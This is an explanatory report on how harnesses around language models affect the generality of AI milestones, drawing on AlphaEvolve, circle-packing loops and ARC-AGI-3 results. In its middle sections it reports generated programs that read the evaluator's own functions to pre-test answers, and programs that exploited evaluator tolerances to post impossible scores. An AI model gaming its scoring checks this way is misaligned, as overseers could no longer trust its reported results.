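# Bespoke and reusable harnesses: judging how general an AI milestone is

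## What a harness is, and what "reusable" means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. By itself it cannot run the code it writes, test an answer or keep notes from one session to the next. Developers add these abilities with ordinary software around the model, which they call a harness or sometimes a scaffold. Many results that people treat as AI milestones, such as a new mathematical construction or a record benchmark score, came from a model working inside a harness. How much we can infer from such a result about the next problem depends partly on whether developers built the harness for that one problem or can run it unchanged on others.

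The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model, meaning one that acts over many steps without a person guiding each of them, as a language model plus a harness. According to de Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a harness needs four parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools through which the model can affect something outside itself; a way to manage the text the model sees at each step; and controls, such as limits and checks, that work whether or not the model follows instructions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds where the system stores its state and when it may stop. Anthropic's coding product Claude Code is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it. In machine learning, "harness" also has an older meaning, which is software that runs a benchmark and marks the results from outside. This report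 is about harnesses that take part in the work itself.

### A small example: packing circles

Researchers often use this puzzle as a test problem: place 26 circles of any sizes in a square with sides of length 1, so that none overlap and their radii add up to as much as possible. The usual reference score is 2.635, from Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve. A simple harness for this puzzle works as follows.

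1. People write a statement of the problem and a starting program that produces a valid but poor arrangement.
2. The harness builds a prompt from the statement, some earlier programs and their scores.
3. The model replies with a new program.
4. The harness runs the program and scores the circles that come out.
5. The harness stores the program with its score and goes back to step 2. When the budget of model calls runs out, it returns the best program found.

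Steps 2 to 5 are the loop. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) gives it in seven lines of pseudocode, using a task *q*, a model *f*, a prompt generator *h* and a scoring function Eval. On each pass, *h* turns *q* and the record of past attempts into a prompt, *f* turns the prompt into a response, and Eval(*q*, response) gives the score. Of these four parts, only *q* and Eval have to refer to circles.

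Suppose circle *i* has centre (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and radius *r*ᵢ. The scoring function, or evaluator, checks that *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ both lie between *r*ᵢ and 1 − *r*ᵢ, which keeps the circle inside the square. It also checks that the centres of each of the 325 pairs of circles are at least the sum of their radii apart, which keeps the circles from overlapping. If every check passes, the score is the sum of all 26 radii. *Escher-Loop* (2026) uses the same formula. The evaluator in *EvoAlloc* (2026) is deterministic and contains no language model, so persuasive wording cannot raise a score.

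Xing and colleagues followed individual runs of such a loop with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and divided each score by 2.635. In one run, the best score was 0.558 until round 13, when the model first wrote a program that called a standard numerical optimiser instead of placing every circle by a fixed rule. The score jumped to 0.840 and reached 0.998 by round 24. In another run with identical settings, the model used fixed rules for 437 rounds and scored no higher than 0.82. In round 438 it wrote a program that used the optimiser, and the score rose to 0.983.

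### Running it on a different problem

Xing and colleagues also ran the loop on other geometry problems. One is to place 16 points in the plane so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the largest distance. The table compares the two problems.

| Part | 26 circles | 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | The same |
| Loop | Ask, run, score, keep the best, ask again | The same |
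| Evaluator | Checks walls and overlaps, adds up the radii | Compares the smallest distance with the largest |
| Starting program | An arrangement scoring about 0.36 | Random points scoring about 0.02 |
| Advice that would help | Call a numerical optimiser | Place the points on two rings by formula |

The last row matters because a hint that helps a slow run on one problem can hurt a run on a similar problem. On the circles, accepted programs that used the optimiser averaged 0.99, against 0.64 for the rest. On the points, those that used it averaged 0.59, against 0.73 for the rest.

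The circle-packing prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026) includes such hints: dense packings often follow hexagonal patterns, the edges of the square disturb these patterns, and the score to match is 2.635. It also includes an instruction to write a program that puts each circle in a specific position "rather than an iterative search algorithm". This instruction seems to steer the model away from the kind of program that did best in the runs above, so expert guidance does not always help, even on the problem it was written for.

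A problem's task-specific set-up is everything people write anew for it: the evaluator, the starting program, the prompt and the advice. People may add some of it late. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) had models write programs to cut the cost of moving data between cloud providers. Some programs searched the running code for the evaluator's functions and used them to try out answers in advance. Genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. That filter is also part of the task-specific set-up, though the researchers added it only after looking at the output.

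A bespoke harness has tools, control flow or advice that people made for one problem or one narrow family of problems. A reusable harness runs the same code on many different problems, and only the problem statement changes. The statement can include an evaluator, because a harness that improves answers in a loop needs some way to tell a better answer from a worse one. If someone writes the hexagon hints into the harness's code, the harness becomes bespoke. If the hints are in a separate file that the user replaces for each problem, the code remains reusable, but the result still depends partly on the hints, so anyone judging a milestone has to look at both the code and the file.

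A reusable harness need not work equally well on every task. Sakarvadia and colleagues ran each of 15 harnesses on five tasks, including circle packing, a travelling-salesperson route through 100 cities and the wording of a prompt for school mathematics problems. For each task they supplied a starting solution, instructions, a scoring rule and a budget. The best harness depended on the task and the model. They also tried asking the model repeatedly from the same starting point, without showing it any later attempts. This typically did worse than their loops on the route problem but better on circle packing.

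### Two ways to judge a milestone

One response to a milestone is to discount it because a harness was involved at all. The official leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, launched with a similar policy. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), official scores would come from models without a harness, because a designer can put enough human instruction into a harness to raise the score on these games without improving performance on anything else. The foundation wanted to measure the AI system, not the human intelligence that went into preparing it for the test.

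The worry is sound, but "no harness" is hard to define. Even the foundation's bare test used a fixed system prompt and carried each reply forward to the next turn, and a model might use tools behind its provider's interface, unseen by outsiders. What counts as a harness also changes over time. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, began as a technique that outsiders applied to models, and OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1. The foundation expects the most general harness ideas to keep being built into models. A rule against harnesses would have discounted chain-of-thought in its first years and credited it afterwards, although the technique was much the same.

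Another response is to ask whether the same harness would work on the next problem. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) argue that if an engineer has to inspect the failures, add tools and rework the control flow for every new task, the improvement is in the engineer's understanding, which the engineer transfers into the system by hand. The objection doesn't apply to a harness that nobody redesigns. If the harness carries over, people did the work once, and success on one problem is some evidence about others. Otherwise, it is evidence only about problems for which somebody equally skilled will do the work again.

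Reusability is therefore evidence of generality, but a milestone might also show that something is possible. If a program outputs 26 circles whose radii sum to 2.636 and the evaluator finds no overlap, then such a packing exists, regardless of how many hints the prompt contained or how many runs failed first. A mathematician who wanted the packing may care only that it exists, in which case a bespoke harness is as useful as any other.

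Usefulness is different again, since it depends on what the result is worth and what it cost. A harness that can solve only one scheduling problem is still useful if it saves a company a lot of money. The ARC Prize Foundation calls better harnesses economically valuable but warns against reading their scores as progress towards artificial general intelligence. A harness can also be general without being useful, if it runs on a hundred problems but produces nothing that anyone wanted. In disputes over a milestone, one person is often defending its possibility or its usefulness while another attacks its generality, and both can be right.

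### Chollet's idea: new to the system, or new to its developers

The reasoning behind the reusability test draws heavily on *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks such as board games, because skill depends on what developers put into a system as well as on how well the system learns. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can in effect give a system as much skill as they like at a chosen task, and its score then doesn't show how poorly it might do on other tasks.

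Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The formal version, which ARC Prize quotes on its website, measures this efficiency over a range of tasks and accounts for priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is what it gets to practise on, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the tasks depart from both. The hexagon hints are priors here. If one system reaches 2.635 with the hints and another reaches it without them, they are equally skilled, but the second had to generalize further.

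A task can also be new in two senses. It may be new only to the system, as when a chess program meets a position it has never seen, though its programmers knew it would play chess and could prepare it for the game. A harder case is a task that is new to the developers as well. Chollet calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalization, because the test takes into account what the developers knew as well as what the system has met. The ARC Prize Foundation compares it to a person who walks into a testing centre with no prior knowledge of the benchmark.

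How well a new problem tests a harness's reusability depends on whether the builders had that problem, or close relatives of it, in mind when they wrote the code. The person running the harness has to know the problem, since somebody must state it and supply an evaluator. If a harness was tuned on 26 circles, running it on 27 is a weak test, because the problem is new to the system but hardly new to its builders. The 16-point problem would be a better test, and a scheduling problem better still.

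Not everyone accepts the definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Judging a harness requires only the much weaker assumption that success on a task the builders prepared for is weaker evidence about unforeseen tasks than success on one they did not prepare for, and that is difficult to dispute.

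### History: Atari and AlphaZero

Harnesses for language models have two well-known precedents in game-playing programs. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented a program that learned Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The researchers used one algorithm, one network design and one group of settings on 49 games, but trained a different network for each. They chose the settings by informal trials on five of the games, then held them fixed for the others. The program passed 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games, and the published results include the games where it failed, such as Montezuma's Revenge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and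 Go by playing against itself. Its search settings were the same for all three games except for the amount of random exploration, which the researchers scaled to the typical number of legal moves. Its chess opponent, Stockfish, was closer to what would now be a bespoke design, with features and search rules that experts had refined for chess alone. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. Silver and colleagues still trained a separate copy for each game, so in both projects the learning method carried over between games, but no single trained player could move from one game to another.

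## Listing what changed from one problem to the next

Silver and colleagues could list what they changed when AlphaZero moved from chess to Go: the rules, the amount of random exploration and the trained copy. Anyone judging a milestone can do the same for a harness by listing every part used on two or more problems and marking each one "same every time" or "written for this problem". The marks show where people had to do new work and roughly how much the next problem would need.

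AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system behind the usual reference score for circle packing, is a good example to practise on because much about its use is public. The company introduced it in a white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), as a tool for a broad range of scientific and engineering problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) then described its use on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known result for 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Georgiev and colleagues caution that AlphaEvolve is not a general solver for mathematics. It suits problems where the aim is to construct something that scores well, such as a packing, so even a perfect record of reuse would be evidence only about problems of that type.

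### The loop

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each an attempt at the problem. People write a few simple ones to start. In each round, the harness puts some of the higher-scoring programs in a prompt, along with any advice from the user. A language model replies with altered versions, which the developers call mutations. The evaluator runs and scores each new program. Programs with high scores stay in the population and can appear in later prompts, and the rest drop out.

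Suppose the problem is to draw 50 dots and join as many pairs as possible with lines, without making a triangle or a closed circuit of four lines. An ordinary search would start from a random drawing, add or remove one line at a time, and keep the changes that help. AlphaEvolve instead changes the program that makes the drawing. Calling the model takes far more computation than changing a line, so the harness tries far fewer drawings. Georgiev and colleagues think this is often worthwhile, because many of the best mathematical objects have a short description in code, while the mediocre drawings where an ordinary search gets stuck may have none. Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, explains in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that the model's errors do little harm, because most score badly and disappear, and a few lead to kinds of solution that the population did not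 yet contain.

Nothing in the loop refers to dots and lines. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve in theoretical computer science to find structures that show how hard certain optimization problems are to solve even approximately. The loop is therefore marked "same every time", though outsiders can't fully verify this. Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) contains the prompt, evaluator and starting program for many of the 67 problems, so outsiders can check what people wrote for those. It doesn't contain AlphaEvolve's code, so they have to trust the developers that everything else stayed the same. The repository also changes over time, so an inventory should be dated. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, cites the repository as it stood on 11 July 2026.

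### Search mode and generalizer mode

In the simplest arrangement, each program outputs one answer, so each slow and expensive model call produces one attempt. In search mode, each program is itself a search method. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and its score is the score of that object. One model call can then lead to millions of quick attempts. Each new program starts from the best object so far and has to improve it. This favours programs that search widely early in a run and programs that make small repairs later. The final object often comes from a chain of such programs, which are in effect tools that the model wrote for the problem. The last program in the chain may do poorly if run alone from a random start.

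Georgiev and colleagues developed search mode after the first problem they tried. On that problem, they asked the model for a mathematical function directly and wrote their own code to test thousands of simple variations on each suggestion. The results were poor, partly because the team had devised the variations itself, which restricted the search. Search mode later became their standard method whenever they wanted a good construction and did not need to understand how the program found it. A part can therefore start as a repair for one problem and become reusable later, so the inventory should record whether people had to change it for the problem in question.

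In generalizer mode, a single program must solve the problem for every size *n*, and the evaluator runs it on a range of sizes and averages the scores. The hope is that the model will see good answers for small *n* in its prompt and write down the pattern behind them. Georgiev and colleagues found that this worked better when they showed the model less data, limited to the answers for small *n*.

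They used this mode on Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and every column keeps exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. An easy method needs 2*n* − 2 tiles, which is 4,048 for the competition's 2025 × 2025 grid, where the true minimum is 2,112. The prompt specified a method that works for all *n*, but the evaluator tested only values of *n* that are perfect squares, such as 2025. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal on perfect squares, but the one whose scores the paper plots for every *n* had uneven results on other sizes. When the prompt and the evaluator differ, the inventory should record what the evaluator tested, because the evaluator determines which programs are kept.

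Both modes are recipes that people reused across many problems, but somebody still had to choose between them each time.

### What changed since FunSearch

AlphaEvolve took the idea of searching among programs from FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind harness known for new results on the cap set problem. *FunSearch* (Fawzi, 2026) defines a cap set as a collection of points, with coordinates taken modulo 3, in which no three points form an arithmetic progression. The problem is to find how large such a collection can be, and the version with four coordinates is the card game SET. The table follows Google DeepMind's own comparison of the two harnesses, which Georgiev and colleagues reproduce.

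| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Model replies used | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | Benefits from the strongest models |
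| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Rich context and feedback |
| Scores it can optimise | One | Several at once |

Most of these changes make the harness more reusable, because the same code can run on more kinds of problem. AlphaEvolve can work on problems whose answers take two hours to score, for example, which FunSearch could not. But the change to the prompt also makes successes harder to judge from the code alone, because more of the task-specific set-up can be in the prompt. FunSearch's prompts held only earlier solutions, which left people little room to add advice. AlphaEvolve's prompts can hold hints of any length, and Tao reports that uploading PDFs of relevant papers sometimes improved the results.

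### What people wrote for each problem

The largest item is usually the evaluator. Writing one involves more than translating the problem into code, because some ways of scoring the same problem guide the search much better than others. One of the 67 problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Instead of simply counting the cylinders that touch, Georgiev and colleagues measured how far each pair was from the right distance, so that a near miss scored better than a wide one. This made the search faster and more successful.

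Many problems also need a discretization, a way to replace a continuous object with a finite list of numbers. A computer cannot score every possible function, so people might allow only step functions, which are flat except at a fixed number of jumps. But Tao writes that letting AlphaEvolve choose its own discretization settings worked well, provided the evaluator was strict about rounding errors.

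How people set up the object can matter more than the search method. In one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve reached 0.3521 with test functions built from Hermite polynomials and 0.3216 with ones built from Laguerre polynomials. Both choices came from earlier papers. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran three search methods on the Hermite version, and all three reached 0.3521. When they rewrote the problem to be easier to optimise and cover more functions, all three improved to 0.3482.

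Choosing a starting program also takes judgement. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which covers similar loops in computer systems research, describes a problem where the search got stuck because the starting program was very simple. In another problem, a simple starting program led to better results than a strong one, because the strong one kept the search close to its own approach. The paper recommends starting from three to five different programs.

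People also choose the model and the length of the run. For the autocorrelation problem described below, Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a cheap model many times, for a few dollars in model calls. The cheap model could not produce the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets, also described below.

The length of a run may depend on other people's results. On a second autocorrelation problem, where a higher score is better, a quick experiment by Georgiev and colleagues raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust an answer in the direction that improves it fastest. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues ran their experiment for longer. Within a few hours its programs were also using gradient-based methods, and the score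 later rose to 0.961. They do not mention giving it any new advice, but they now knew that a higher score was possible. An inventory should therefore record how long each run lasted and why people stopped or resumed it.

This preparation took up to a few hours per problem on average. For a problem about routing traffic around a ring-shaped network, the team estimated that their work took hours and the earlier work had taken weeks. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, and that his team got comparable results in a day or two, though they weren't experts in many of the fields. Tao adds that they could often adapt a prompt or an evaluator from one problem to a similar one, so some of the parts marked "written for this problem" were edits of earlier ones.

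A few hours per problem is strong evidence that AlphaEvolve is reusable, since nobody can redesign a complex harness 67 times at that rate. It is weaker evidence of how long other people would need, because the team included some very accomplished mathematicians and reports getting better at prompting AlphaEvolve with use.

### Repairs after the first run

A high score sometimes came from a fault in the evaluator. One problem asks for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the evaluator counted different distances as equal. In the published version, the evaluator penalises polygons with very short sides.

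Another problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given number of connections. The programs had to return 100 networks, and each network became a point on a chart of triangles against connections. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. Soon the area fell below the known optimum, which should have been impossible. The true boundary bulges upwards in places, and the programs had spaced the points so that the straight lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The team replaced the lines with a boundary that provably never drops below the true one, and the search then converged on the correct answer.

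They had to be similarly careful with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks the sofa only at certain moments might miss it passing through a wall between those moments. Their evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time.

These repairs belong in the inventory under "written for this problem", like the filter that Sakarvadia and colleagues added after looking at their output. They are easy to miss because the published evaluator is the repaired one. Making them also requires someone who can recognise an impossible score. In the triangle problem, mathematicians already knew the optimum, so the fault was obvious. On an open problem, the same fault might look like a discovery until somebody checked the construction independently.

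### Advice from experts

Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert on the problem, and that results nearly always improved a good deal when the prompt included an insightful suggestion from an expert. They base this on experience rather than a controlled comparison of users, though for some problems they report scores with and without advice.

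| Problem | Without advice | What people added | With advice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases: cover every whole number up to *n* with differences between as few integers as possible (lower is better) | No better than the record of 2.6571 | Working code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets | 2.6390 | Unknown, but at least 2.434 |
| Erdős discrepancy: a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums along evenly spaced terms stay small (longer is better) | 200 terms | Try sequences that are multiplicative, or nearly so | 380 terms in the same time | 1,160 terms |
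| Hardy–Littlewood inequality, in generalizer mode (higher is better) | 1.5 | Hints such as a construction from an earlier paper | About 1.533 | 1.5675 |

People added much more for some problems than for others. For difference bases, they supplied working code for a known construction, and AlphaEvolve started from it and improved on the record. For the Erdős problem, they supplied one idea in a sentence, and the sequence nearly doubled in length but remained far from the best possible. In the Hardy–Littlewood case, the new answers were essentially variations on the hints.

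Tao reports that AlphaEvolve struggled to use the structure of problems in analytic number theory, even with suitable expert hints. It did well on several other problems without human hints, such as improving a record about sums and differences of integers from 1.0598 to 1.1219. The inventory therefore has to list the advice given for each problem, because an average would not show which successes depended on it.

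Gideoni and colleagues provide an outside check with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source harness similar to AlphaEvolve. They ran it on the 26-circle problem three times with its usual prompt, which includes expert suggestions such as putting circles in the corners, and three times with a minimal prompt that had very little such advice, keeping all other settings the same. The harness reached the published score in all three runs with the usual prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt. Three runs of each is few, but the result fits what Georgiev and colleagues describe. It also shows how someone could mistake a better prompt for a better harness.

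### Stating a problem and suggesting a strategy

Counting any of this against a harness may seem unfair, because every solver has to be told the problem, and mathematicians also read earlier papers and take suggestions from colleagues.

The objection is right about the problem statement. Someone has to specify which objects are allowed and what makes one better than another, so no harness should lose credit for needing that. A suggestion about how to find a good object is different, because it requires someone who already understands something about the solution. One way to separate the two is to ask what a person would need to mark finished answers. That information belongs to the statement, and anything else is a hint. Two of AlphaEvolve's problems show how well this test works.

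**Nikodym sets.** The plane over a number system with *q* elements has *q*² points. In this problem, *q* is the square of a prime number. A Nikodym set is a collection of these points such that every point of the plane lies on some line whose other points all belong to the collection. The whole plane is a Nikodym set, so the challenge is to leave out as many points as possible.

Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets of size *q*² − O(*q* log *q*), where O(*q* log *q*) is at most a fixed multiple of *q* log *q*. The team reran the experiment and told it in the prompt that a set of size *q*² − *q*^(3/2) + O(*q* log *q*) was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a small multiple of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually found several different sets of the size in the prompt. For *q* = 101² = 10,201, *q* log *q* is about 94,000 and *q*^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, so ignoring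 the fixed multiples, the sets in the second experiment left out about eleven times as many points.

The addition was a hint, because the marker would need only the definition of a Nikodym set and a way to count points, not the knowledge that a smaller set exists. It gave a target but no method, much like the 2.635 in a circle-packing prompt. It is unclear why the hint helped so much, and Georgiev and colleagues call the effect curious. It may have kept the model from making only small refinements to what it had. The formula itself might also have been a clue, because *q*^(3/2) is the cube of the prime, and the larger number system contains a smaller one with that prime number of elements.

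**The autocorrelation constant.** Take a function *f* that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution is the function (*f* ∗ *f*)(*t*) = ∫ *f*(*t* − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, and the score is

max (*f* ∗ *f*) / (∫ *f*)².

If the area under *f* is 1, then the area under *f* ∗ *f* is also 1, over an interval of length 1, so its average height is 1 and its peak is at least 1. The question is how close to flat *f* ∗ *f* can be. A constant *f* scores 2. A better formula scores π/2, or about 1.5708, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible. Researchers then improved on it with step functions and a Newton-type method, which picks a promising direction in which to change the function and moves the best distance that way. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992. Any function with a lower score improves the known upper bound on the constant.

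Georgiev and colleagues described the Newton-type method to AlphaEvolve, which then produced search programs that lowered the score to 1.5032. The marker would need only the conditions on *f* and the formula for the score to grade an answer, so the method was a hint, and it was clearly also a strategy.

Its contribution is harder to judge, because they give no result for the same experiment without it. The nearest comparison comes from Gideoni and colleagues, whose three search methods scored between 1.519 and 1.535 with minimal prompts and a budget of $20 each. None of them reached the old record, which AlphaEvolve could beat for a few dollars in model calls. This suggests money was not the obstacle. However, the harnesses and models also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from the method in the prompt.

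Separating statement from strategy works for the autocorrelation constant but is too coarse for Nikodym sets, so an inventory should list targets in their own row. A target is easy to supply when it is just the current record, since anyone can look that up and a user could routinely include it in every prompt. Selecting and explaining a method takes more understanding.

But the larger hint can be the less damaging one. With the Nikodym target, AlphaEvolve matched a bound that mathematicians already had, and nobody could truthfully supply such a target for a size no one had reached. The Newton-type method was already in the literature, as methods often are for open problems, and AlphaEvolve used it to beat the score reached by the method's inventors. The autocorrelation result is therefore better evidence of what AlphaEvolve could do on another open problem, provided somebody finds the right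 paper to put in the prompt. If the harness searched the literature itself, with the same code for every problem, finding the paper would count as "same every time".

A model can get hints from its training data as well as from the prompt. On a classical inequality whose best function is the Gaussian (bell curve), the model proposed a Gaussian within the first few rounds, presumably because the result was in its training data. The team sometimes disguised a problem to prevent this. In a test based on the prime number theorem, they said only that the hidden score was related to number theory. AlphaEvolve still produced variants of the Möbius function, a standard tool for that theorem, but its score of 0.938 fell short of the 0.9926 that mathematicians reached with the same kind of argument in the nineteenth century.

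### Steps added after the loop

A milestone may also depend on work done after the loop has finished. In the same kind of finite number system, a Kakeya set is a collection of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is again to use as few points as possible. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode, so each program had to work for many prime numbers *p*. In three dimensions it found a construction with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4. When *p* is 5, the bound is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same two leading terms, so the improvement was small.

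AlphaEvolve's evaluator could test only particular primes. To get a proof for all primes, the team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a proof and a formula for the number of points. The team compared the formula with the actual counts for several primes. Then AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

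This sequence did not carry over to four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found a good construction there too, but Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was no exact formula to compare with the counts either, so the team checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The loop was the same in three and four dimensions, but a claim that "the system" discovers and proves results would be true in three and only partly true in four. Each step after the loop therefore needs its own row.

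The four-dimensional case also shows why the inventory should include what people did *not* supply. The team first thought the construction was a clear improvement, then found essentially the same one in an earlier paper by Bukh and Chao, which they had not given to AlphaEvolve. Tao says it is unclear whether the model had absorbed the construction in training, picked up related ideas or arrived at it independently.

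### The completed inventory

The table lists the parts for three of the problems above. Where people reused a tool but decided each time whether to use it, the entry shows both facts. The row for hints is based on the paper's description. If a problem has a notebook in the repository, readers who need to be certain can also read the full prompt there.

| Part | Nikodym sets in the plane | Autocorrelation constant | Kakeya sets in three dimensions | Mark |
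|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Select, mutate, score, keep | The same | The same | Same every time, on the developers' word |
| Mode | Generalizer | Search | Generalizer | Same recipes, chosen for this problem |
| Evaluator | Average size of the sets over many values of *q* | Peak of *f* ∗ *f* divided by the squared area of *f* | Average size of the sets over many primes | Written for this problem |
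| Starting program | A simple program that outputs points | A simple program that searches for a function | A simple program that outputs points | Written for this problem |
| Discretization | None, because the sets are finite | Step functions | None, because the sets are finite | Written for this problem |
| Target | The size *q*² − *q*^(3/2) + O(*q* log *q*), in the second experiment only | None reported | None reported | Written for this problem |
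| Advice on method | None in the two experiments compared | A Newton-type method from the literature | None reported | Written for this problem |
| Steps after the loop | Deep Think, for a formula | None, because a function with that score proves the bound | Deep Think, a comparison with actual counts, then AlphaProof | Same tools, chosen for this problem |

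## Telling a harness fitted to a model from one fitted to a task

The inventory for AlphaEvolve compares the harness across problems but not across language models. A part that stays the same for every problem may still work only with one company's models. Testing whether a harness carries over between tasks requires changing the task and keeping the model, while testing whether it carries over between models requires the reverse. A harness can pass either test and fail the other. A success with a harness that suits only one model may still be good evidence about other tasks, but only for people who use that model.

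The difference became important in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score on the benchmark was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and the actions that are currently legal. The player gets no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but players have to discover this by trying actions and watching what changes. They also have to work out what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it.

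The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model earns credit for each level it completes, but less if it takes more actions than the baseline. A score of 100% means it completed every level in no more actions than the baseline. This is a high standard, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

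Anyone can play the 25 public games. Official scores for leading models come from a different set, which ARC Prize calls semi-private because it has to send the games to the model providers' servers during a test. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires providers to agree not to keep the data.

### What the two harnesses do

Both harnesses show the model the game and carry out the action it chooses. They differ in how much of its earlier work the model can still see on the next turn.

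Models like Astra write private reasoning before they reply, and outsiders can't read it. The Standard harness carries none of this reasoning forward, so the model keeps only a record of its moves and any notes it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI examined the official harness in July 2026 and found that in long games it also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model then had to work out much of the game again at each turn, with a shrinking record of what it had already tried.

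The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that the model's provider designed. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, so the model can build on its earlier plans. The other is compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. Developers who use OpenAI's interface can turn on both with ordinary settings.

Neither harness gives the model tools for running code or searching the web. The testing policy excludes such tools by default and requires any exception to be declared. In a separate experiment with a code sandbox, Astra wrote its own tools for each game, but neither of the two scores above came from that experiment.

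### Astra's scores and costs

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does. The table shows the results on the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
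| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's score varies by 45 points with reasoning effort in the Standard harness, but by only about three in the Provider Adapter harness. The three-point difference might be noise, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no private reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

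The bottom row is the most puzzling. With reasoning set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that gain probably came from compaction or some other difference in how the harnesses keep the conversation. ARC Prize turned both features on together, so the published scores do not show how much each contributed. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because, without private reasoning, it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

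The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. ARC Prize compared the two harnesses on 167 game-reasoning pairs (one game played at one level of effort) that both had solved. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and were about 3.66 times as fast. The comparison leaves out every game that Astra solved only with the adapter, so it measures savings only on games that Astra could solve without one.

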